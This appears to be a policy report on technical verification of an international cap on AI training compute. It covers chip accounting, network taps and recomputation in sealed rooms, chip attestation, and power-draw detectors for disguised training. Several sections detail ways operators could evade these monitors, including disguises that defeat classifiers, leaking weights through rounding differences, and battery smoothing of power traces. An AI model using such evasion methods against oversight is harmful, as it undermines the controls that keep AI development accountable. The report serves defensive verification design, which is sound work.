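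Chinese officials have treated American tracking as a possible back door, a hidden way into the machine. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls in Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

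Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that if Washington made location checks a condition of export, American regulators could learn where even a European or Asian research institute's servers are and whether they are working. It also argues that American inspections of foreign data centres would challenge the host country's sovereignty and data security, and would turn the sites into something like a US "enclave".

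A locator that only signs messages can't switch a chip off or copy a model's weights. But it needs software from the chipmaker and an outside connection, and Beijing would have trouble proving that the software did nothing else. The chips' locations could also be sensitive.

The objection is strongest against a system run by an American company whose data American officials read. An agreement could instead have each country track the chips on its own territory and let the other audit its register. Inspectors with cameras and seals need no access to the chips' software, so China might find them easier to accept than a signal from the chip, even though they are more intrusive in other ways.

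### How much error a cap could tolerate

In the balance sheet above, inspectors could not account for 20,000 of one million H100-equivalents, or 2%. Suppose somebody is secretly using them all for one training run. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% of top speed, they would deliver in 180 days

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A 2% error is therefore slightly too large for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The next table reverses the calculation to show how many hidden chips it would take to reach a given limit in 180 days.

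| Limit on a training run | Hidden H100s needed | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 160 | 0.016% |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 1,600 | 0.16% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (roughly the largest runs of 2025) | 80,000 | 8% |

A chip count accurate to within 1% could support a cap of 10^26 FLOP in a country with a million chips, but not the draft treaty's lower cap. That cap would require detecting 160 missing chips in a million, and owners would lose track of far more than that through ordinary repairs. For a cap that low, the count can only supplement other checks, such as the draft's ban on unmonitored groups of more than 16 chips.

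These tolerances depend on how long a cheater can train. Training for a full year would take half as many chips, and using 8-bit numbers would halve that again, so a careful negotiator would aim for an error perhaps a quarter the size of those in the table. A cheater who hid the chips in many small places would need more of them, because scattered training wastes some of their computing power.

The same percentage also represents far more chips in the United States than in China. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents and China has about 2 million, so a 2% error would be about 250,000 American chips but 40,000 Chinese ones. To keep the gap below 16,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for American chips to within 0.13% and Chinese chips to within 0.8%. An agreement should therefore set the permitted gap as a number of chips. A fixed number would require the United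 States to keep much more exact records than China, although a few large cloud companies own most American chips and already track them in detail.

### Chips made before the agreement

The number of chips each side already has at the start is the hardest part of the accounting to get right. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory onwards, but for existing chips they have only the owner's declaration and whatever records the manufacturer kept.

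Nvidia's records can show how many chips it sold and to whom, but not where the chips went after that. If the records showed 20 million chips and all countries together declared 19 million, nobody could tell from the totals which country had the missing million. For Chinese-made chips, the records are in China's own factories, where no foreign inspector was watching. For smuggled chips alone, the high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 80 times the 16,000 that could be tolerated under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

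Old chips also make up a smaller share of the total as production grows, but the tolerance is a fixed number of chips, and new production doesn't shrink a hidden stock. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If brought together, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. Some hidden chips will fail each year, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, two-thirds of them would have to fail every year just to keep the danger constant.

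Governments could account for some of the old chips by having owners declare them, perhaps under an amnesty, and then having inspectors count and seal them. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second processor to existing chips to report their location. These measures work only for declared chips. Each side would have to rely on its intelligence agencies to find the sites where undeclared chips are running.

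Factories add to the stock of unregistered chips every quarter until registration begins. Scher and Thiergart therefore include tracking existing chips and the supply chain in the work that has to start early. The Chip Security Act would begin some of this tracking for American exports without needing China's agreement.

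## How could inspectors check a data centre's work without learning its secrets?

After counting the chips in a declared data centre, inspectors still need to know what the chips are computing. To protect the operator's secrets, most proposals have computers in a sealed room examine the material and report to the inspectors only whether the operator's account is true.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues, several of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, divide the problem into two goals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The first is to show that declared uses of compute follow the rules, which means confirming that models and outputs came from the stated code and data and have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Checking a data centre's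 work can help with both goals, except for ruling out undeclared uses in hidden data centres.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which draws on different evidence.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Does it need new technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its activity | Yes, though some chips have basic versions |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Yes, but it could work with existing chips |
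| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | Yes, but it could work with existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | No |
| National intelligence | Spying and other state sources | No |

In principle, each layer, once complete, could verify an agreement alone, so a cheating state would have to get past all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. The last three layers could start soon, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

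### Records, fingerprints and a sealed room

The main technical scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file to identify it. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

Suppose a Chinese company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and American officials want to check its work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a scheme that would work roughly as follows:

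1. The two sides draw a boundary around a group of chips. Guards, cameras and inspections ensure that data can cross it only through agreed cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the passing data and computes a hash for every small batch. Only the hashes go to the American side.
3. The company keeps the data, along with a manifest, which states which job each stretch of data belongs to.
4. Days or months later, the American side picks some hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching data to a sealed room in its own building.
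5. Computers in the room confirm that the data produce those hashes. They then repeat the calculation from the stated inputs and compare the results.
6. Other software in the room checks the work against the rules, for instance that the model is on an approved list.
7. The room releases a verdict. If there is no problem, the verdict contains only the hashes that passed.

The company cannot rewrite its record after learning which part the Americans have picked, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. If the data are missing, the company fails the check. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design of this kind in a 2023 paper on enforcing rules about large training runs by monitoring compute.

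A tap that only copies and hashes data can be very simple, which makes it harder to attack and easier to inspect. The complicated software stays in the sealed room, where engineers can update it. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so they might later catch a company that fooled the original checks.

Hashes do not protect secrets completely. If a data centre sends out its answers one token at a time, the American side could compute the hash of every possible token and look up the matches. Putting more text into each hash prevents this by creating too many possibilities for anyone to try. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) suggest at least ten tokens per hash in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

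To check an answer given to a customer, the room would put the same question to the same model. To check a training run, it could load a saved copy of the weights, repeat a few steps on the stated data and compare the result with the company's. A room with 200 chips would need more than eight hours to repeat what 100,000 similar chips did in one minute, so it could check only a small sample of a large run.

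Training also makes the boundary harder to draw. Chips serving customers work in groups of a few hundred, with fairly little data entering or leaving each group, but a training run may connect every chip in the building. The boundary then has to surround the whole cluster, or engineers have to tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, while optical taps on the internal links would add about 0.2% to 1.5%. Many of the shortest internal links use copper, and tapping those would require the equipment makers' help and at least a year's work before production could begin.

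### How many records must inspectors check?

If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors draw n of them at random, each draw has a probability of 1 − f of missing. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, they need to check 3,000 for the same chance. These sample sizes are about the same for a million records as for a billion.

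The smallest violation inspectors need to catch depends on the limit in the agreement. Over 180 days, a cheat would need about 16,000 H100s to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but only about 160 to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. The table shows how many samples inspectors would need for a 95% chance of catching such a run if the operator had disguised it as permitted work.

| Where inspectors sample | H100-equivalents there | Samples for a cap of 10^26 FLOP | Samples for a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
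|---|---|---|---|
| One large data centre | 100,000 | 18 | About 1,900 |
| All of China | 2 million | About 370 | About 37,000 |
| All of the United States | 12 million | About 2,200 | About 225,000 |

These figures assume that every record represents the same amount of computing and that recomputation exposes every false record. If it exposed only half of them, inspectors would need about twice as many samples. Even the largest figure is only about 1,250 samples a day, while a working system would be expected to screen millions of jobs daily, according to Cankaya's overview. A low cap therefore looks much more practical for sampling records than for counting chips.

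But sampling checks only recorded jobs, so it would miss any that an operator left out of the manifest. To catch these, inspectors would add up how long the declared jobs should have taken and compare the total with the time the chips had available. Power meters and other outside sensors could help show whether the chips were busier than the manifest implies.

Random checks work well against a government that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement, because it has to escape detection every time. They work less well if it can blame a failed check on a technical fault. The overview therefore calls for long testing beforehand, so that both sides know what honest errors look like. It also calls for an agreed procedure that reveals more information in stages until they can tell a fault from a violation.

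### When the same calculation gives different results

Recomputation isn't simple, because AI models often give different answers to the same question. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

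In a data centre, the order of calculations can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the results may change one word of an answer, and the model then generates every later word from the changed text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the testers had switched off deliberate randomness.

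Their own method measures how far an answer departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. To vary its answers, the software adds a random number g, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total

z = ℓ + T × g.

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the inspectors' computer has the same seed, it adds the same numbers, so if the operator is honest, any difference can come only from rounding. The computer then subtracts the total for the operator's reported token from the total for its own first choice. The gap is zero when the two tokens match.

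In an invented example, the inspectors' computer scores "river" at 7.31, "stream" at 7.30 and "bank" at 4.20. If the operator reported "stream", the gap from the top score is 0.01, which rounding could explain, but rounding almost certainly could not explain the gap of 3.11 for "bank". A single token is weak evidence, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

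In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect when a model had been replaced by a heavily compressed copy of itself. Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because the computer can process all the tokens at once.

A second version compares a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers and detects the same substitution with just two tokens. But it shows only that the stated model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

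DiFR covers inference but not training. The inspectors' computer needs the model's weights, so a developer with a closed model has to put them into the sealed room. Detection is weaker when the two sides use different chips. For one model, the main version of the test could not reliably separate the smallest changes from honest variation.

False alarms are also a problem in a treaty. Karvonen and colleagues assess detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 3,000 checks of an honest operator would raise about 30 alarms. Inspectors would need to follow up each alarm with a longer test before anyone treated it as evidence of cheating.

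The overview favours repeating the calculation exactly. The operator would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes constantly during inference, and it is a single number. Cankaya has built software that uses such records to imitate a chip's rounding for one small model, but it is slow. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a full-sized model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

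### Whose computers would do the checking?

The computers in the sealed room would hold the operator's most valuable secrets and check whether it had complied. Neither side would trust computers that belonged to the other, because the operator would fear theft and the inspectors would fear a false verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides can physically secure.

The harder problem is showing that its chips contain no hidden circuits. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to the overview, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

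The overview proposes using at least three clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Together they might fill as little as three server racks. All three receive the same data and do the same work, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. If the verifier's cluster added a stolen secret to its verdict, that verdict would not match the one from the operator's cluster and would not be released.

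Each side also needs fast AI chips to repeat the calculations, and it may not trust the company that made them. A simple computer that it does trust could give these chips the inputs but withhold the operator's reported result. A corrupted chip could then match that result only by doing the calculation correctly.

A cluster could still leak one bit of information to the outside by deliberately disagreeing to block the verdict. The overview suggests that the two sides should agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

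Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data that went into it. One system took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

Estimates of how long such a proof would take differ widely. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate pass for each token. The overview assumes one pass can cover about 2,000 tokens, because the answer already exists when the check begins. On that basis, 3,000 checks would take one A100 about 28 days, so 28 A100s could finish them in about a day. Leading models are much larger, though, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

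### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

A tap that only copies data can miss information that an operator hides in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their labels. The June 2026 *Fingerprinting* paper describes a gateway device meant to block both methods. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre would pass through it.

The gateway first overwrites the parts of each message's label that a sender can choose freely, and forwards messages at fixed times. Some of the replacement values must be random, and neither side may choose them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines the two. The gateway then hashes the messages' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.

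A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the hashes to check that the device sends nothing else. The splitter divides a beam of light and has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it far more easily than a chip.

With the gateway and recomputation together, inspectors could confirm that the data leaving the building came from the declared work. This would make it hard for an operator to run a secret job and get the results out. It does not directly show that no secret job took place, and several other things lie outside the design:

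- It does not decide whether the declared work was allowed.
- It cannot detect other data centres.
- It cannot stop signals that leave by another route, so the building needs separate physical protection.
- It does not limit hidden instructions coming in, because customers can write whatever they like.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. If recomputation has to tolerate small differences, an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. The gateway depends heavily on progress towards exact recomputation, which would remove most of the problem.

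An operator might also train a forbidden model and use it inside the building. Inspectors would then need to account for the chips' time or tap the internal links. Alternatively, they could wipe out any hidden model by filling the chips' memory with random data and checking that all of it is there. According to the overview, this should take tens of minutes for a group of chips, or hours if the disks are included.

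Storing the records looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data in a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the data centre's cost. The device does not exist yet, but they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

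### Security features inside the chips

A chip could instead report on its own work. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip can measure the software it has loaded and sign a statement about it with a secret key, a process called attestation. Nvidia's H100 has a version of this feature, which the company sells to customers who want to keep their data private in a rented data centre.

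Attestation could reveal more than a network tap because it takes place where the calculation happens. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer, but for now they are better suited to small jobs. In April 2026 Ansari judged that Nvidia's system could support checks on a single chip but was not ready to attest a whole frontier training run, which may use tens of thousands of chips. Older or insecure chips might also need replacing.

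The greater difficulty in a US-China agreement is that attestation requires trust in the chip's maker. A maker that kept a copy of the keys, or built in a hidden flaw, could make a false statement look genuine, and nobody can repair such a flaw after the chip has left the factory. China would have to rely on signatures from Nvidia's chips, despite its worries about back doors, and the United States would have to rely on signatures from Huawei's. A review cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

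Network taps and recomputation avoid this problem because each side relies on its own equipment, but they need guards, sealed cables and a lot of stored data. They are the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, since they can work with chips already in use. Attestation could still be a useful extra layer, because a cheat would have to defeat both systems at once.

### The first pilots

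Amodo is building a pilot of recomputation, with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A second project puts more emphasis on attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each in a government-funded research institute, where they will run real work during the tests. The company wants to verify three claims:

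- where the chips are
- whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs
- which model they have loaded

Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid's uses attestation by the chips to identify the model, and its network equipment records general information about the traffic but not the full contents. These differences should make it cheaper and less intrusive, but inspectors would have less to recompute if they doubted the operator's account. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation for testing at partner institutes.

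The host institute will run the red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the system. It will choose the tests without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will become public even if they are bad. The targets include detecting a chip that has moved without permission and estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. Lucid has set aside 18 months for the project.

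Neither pilot appears to have published results yet, so there is no public evidence that a complete system would withstand a determined opponent. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports that an Amodo review of the field found good progress on the algorithms but rated recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security as not on track. The review also found that red-teaming of recomputation had not begun.

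Both firms stand to gain from the field's growth. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head, who writes as tomsmilton, has urged the British government to support the field.

The field is small but growing. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes an early workshop where about 40 people largely agreed that the first things to build were devices outside the chips and a sealed cluster for checking. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026.

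Participants in the earlier workshop found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, although Shih and colleagues' group includes Chinese researchers. This shortage of expertise could delay an agreement even if the Western pilots succeed. The scheme works only if each government trusts its own taps and computers, so China would need engineers who could build its half of the equipment and test the other half.

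## Can outside measurements reveal forbidden training?

Network taps and recomputation examine the work itself, so they need sealed rooms and stored records. A power meter is much less intrusive because it copies no data, and inspectors could fit one to an existing data centre. In experiments published in 2026, detectors recognised ordinary training almost every time, but did less well when the operator disguised it in a way they had not encountered before. Power readings alone were also a poor measure of how much computing had taken place.

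### Why training leaves a different trace

During inference, a model only runs a forward pass, which processes text from input to output. Training adds two stages. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. In the optimiser update, the chip changes the weights. This mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the power draw dips briefly. Training also needs memory to store the corrections to the weights.

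When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time, then exchange corrections and wait for the slowest chip. Power drops by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. A service that answers customers does not show this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Training and inference also differ in their network traffic. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) explains that in training, all the racks have to average their corrections after every batch, while inference can stay within a single rack. But this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, so nobody can observe it from outside, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Scher and Thiergart point out that both kinds of work benefit from splitting a model among neighbouring chips, so the difference may disappear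 within one server.

Sensors could sit in three places:

- The chip's own counters report its power, temperature and memory use. These readings are called telemetry. The operator's software reads them, so the operator could falsify them.
- A clamp around a chip's power cable can measure the current millions of times a second. It would belong to the inspectors, but they would need access to every chip they wanted to watch.
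- A meter where power enters a rack or building covers many chips at once, but it samples only about ten times a second and records all their jobs mixed together.

A site's total electrical load is, by itself, weak evidence of what the site is used for. *How to Catch a GPU* calculates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, which many other industrial sites also use.

### Reading the chip's own counters

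Older programs for classifying workloads identified AI training with 95% accuracy on data from MIT's Supercloud computer, but its users were not trying to hide anything. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could detect deliberately disguised AI training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). They recorded nine standard counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and a smaller number of others, such as cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else. The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches it examined. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

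The detection method had to track how the readings changed over time rather than rely on a snapshot. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. On disguises left out of its training, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes attacks designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. Against the hardest family of those attacks, its accuracy fell to 42.6%.

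The averages overstate how well the classifier detects a new disguise the first time it appears, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. In the last round, the existing classifier missed up to 94% of the training in attacks designed against it. A well-funded government could prepare such an attack in secret and use it once.

The results also depend on counters that the operator cannot falsify, and the hardware to guarantee this does not exist yet. Measuring power use with a smart plug may partly help. Several disguises kept the main processor busy, and a plug on one of the test computers recorded this activity while the AI chip's counters did not.

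### A clamp on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, so their measurements did not depend on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads, none of which were disguised. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

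They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not trained on the one being tested. It caught the fourth, which hides small updates in a long stream of real inference, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip from an optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one.

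In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described a different approach, also tested on one H200. Inspectors first record the permitted work on the chip, and a monitor later flags anything that does not resemble it. The monitor does not need examples of training or disguises to learn from. In 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours, using a small model with 168 million weights, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, typically within three seconds.

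The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during that half hour of inference, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about six false alarms an hour.

The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms while that work runs, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator runs some training during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. In one test, training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, and the monitor then missed a hidden run completely. Inspectors would need to witness the recording and later test the monitor with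 known training.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a training run that discarded all its updates. The monitor suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every workload, but it would be much less useful at a commercial data centre where customers can run whatever they like.

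Kimpson also ran the September study's published classifier on the new recordings. The version hardened against disguises labelled all of the permitted prompt reading as training. The version without hardening mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. A classifier that is accurate on one collection of recordings may therefore be inaccurate on another, even when both come from the same model of chip.

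### A meter for the whole building

Power measurements of whole data centres are mostly proprietary, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a simulated one. Its detector looks for the roughly once-a-second cycle in power use that training produces, and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fairly modest meter would be enough if it samples at least twice a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second.

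Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work between updates hid much. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But large training runs last for weeks, so inspectors can add up weak evidence. The method compares each window with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. The share that look at least as suspicious is roughly p, which the method converts into

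e = 1 / (2√p).

It multiplies these values window by window and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7, which lowers the product.

With this rule, set to wrongly flag at most one honest site in 1,000, the method caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest. But in a trial with a small model, the disguise required 93% more compute to train the model equally well. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

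A large battery between the chips and the meter could completely smooth out the regular power swings that training produces. Data centres may install such a battery anyway to protect the grid, so finding one would not be evidence of cheating. Inspectors could place a second meter between the battery and the chips.

### From one chip to a data centre

Detection may get easier with more chips. The training beat changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4%, compared with the 30% drop when many chips exchange corrections. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. But the largest machine they tested had eight chips, and nobody has published such a test on a larger one. Lucid Computing's planned testbed would have only 16.

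Other differences would make a real data centre harder to monitor. It serves many models to many customers, and some permitted work, such as that done by groups of chips that only read prompts, also has a regular beat. Kimpson's monitor relies on a recording that would have to include every kind of permitted work, and nobody has tested how much recording that would take. In one check, when the monitor had a recording from only one session, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. All the experiments used Nvidia chips, so there is no evidence yet about the Huawei chips that inspectors would find in China.

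Even with better sensors, chips that only produced answers for reinforcement learning might never show the trace of training, although they would be helping to train a forbidden model.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A compute cap limits the amount of training, so inspectors need to measure how much work the chips do as well as recognise what type it is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work a perfectly accurate power meter would miss on an A100.

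The energy a chip uses per operation varies. For declared work in the same number format, measurements ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could do the declared work at the low end of that range and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total would still look consistent with the declared work alone.

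Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy reading then leaves room for hidden work, again as a share of capacity, of at most

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26.

Here 0.51 picojoules is the lowest energy measured for a hidden operation, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time, 1 − h. Because it could use shorter numbers that run twice as fast, this sets a second limit of 2(1 − h). The two limits meet when h is 0.42, at 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work.

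This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. A disguise built on a real chip hid 41% of the chip's capacity.

The bound is lower if inspectors know more. The last column of the table applies each share to 100,000 H100s, assuming the A100 results also hold for H100s.

| What inspectors know or assume | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Operations at 100,000 H100s in 180 days |
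|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Also what the declared work costs when they repeat it | 0.34 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Also that the chip was warm throughout | 0.059 | 9 × 10^25 |

Only the last row falls below a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and no row comes near the draft treaty's 10^24. For the lower three rows, inspectors must also know the chip's clock speed, which they have no practical way to measure yet. Without it, repeating the declared work would reduce the bound only to about 1.

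Power readings are therefore better suited to verifying a ban on training at a site than a limit on how much training it does. Even verifying a ban would require a low false-alarm rate.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are violations, using a test that catches 95% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of permitted jobs (its specificity). The test will catch 95 violations, but it will also flag 5% of the 9,900 permitted jobs, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, will be real.

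In general, if a share v of jobs are violations, the share of alarms that are real is

v × sensitivity / [v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity)].

The next table applies error rates from the experiments to the same 10,000 jobs. It assumes each rate holds for a whole job, although the studies measured stretches of different lengths.

| Test | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
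|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter, five minutes, no disguise | 96 | 99 | 49% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter, one day, strongest disguise | 87 | 10 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference. The last test catches the fewest violations, but its alarms are by far the most credible. (Both building-meter rows rest entirely on simulated data.)

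Real violations would probably be much rarer than one job in 100. With a single violation among the 10,000 jobs, the 95% test would raise about 500 false alarms and probably one true alarm. Monitoring every chip separately would produce even more false alarms. At the rate in Kimpson's test, one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips over long periods before treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

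### What measurement adds to recomputation

Even an unreliable alarm can make recomputation more efficient. In the example above, inspectors who repeated the 590 flagged jobs would cover 95 of the 100 violations, compared with about six on average if they picked 590 jobs at random. They should still check some jobs at random, because a cheat who has studied the detector will try to avoid being flagged.

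Baker and colleagues propose that sensors could also help reveal jobs missing from the operator's records. Power readings are still too imprecise to do this well at the level of a compute cap. Repeating the declared work makes the readings more useful, because it shows how much energy that work should have taken. Other sensors could help further, such as an antenna beside the rack that might pick up the clock speed, which a power meter cannot measure.

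Barnett expects that if governments don't trust any of these methods, they may have to let each other see all the work their chips do. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though that would end the income from running permitted models.

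## Could a secret data centre escape detection?

Network taps, recomputation and power meters only help at sites that inspectors know about, so a government that wanted to break a cap on training could use a site it had never declared. At a declared site, inspectors have an address, a list of chips and a claim to test, but to find a secret site they start with a whole country to search. If they find nothing, they still can't rule out a secret site, because it may be well hidden.

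Inspectors would have many more places to search if the secret data centre were small. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. These estimates count only buildings labelled as data centres. The paper concludes that as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of a chip-based agreement to fail. But if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

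### How large a secret site would be

Suppose a secret site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, and each takes about 1.4 kilowatts once servers, networking and cooling are included. The site then draws

20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28 MW.

That is as much electricity as about 23,000 homes use, but many ordinary industrial sites use more. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Their average capacity is 75 MW, and the largest has 500 MW. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW.

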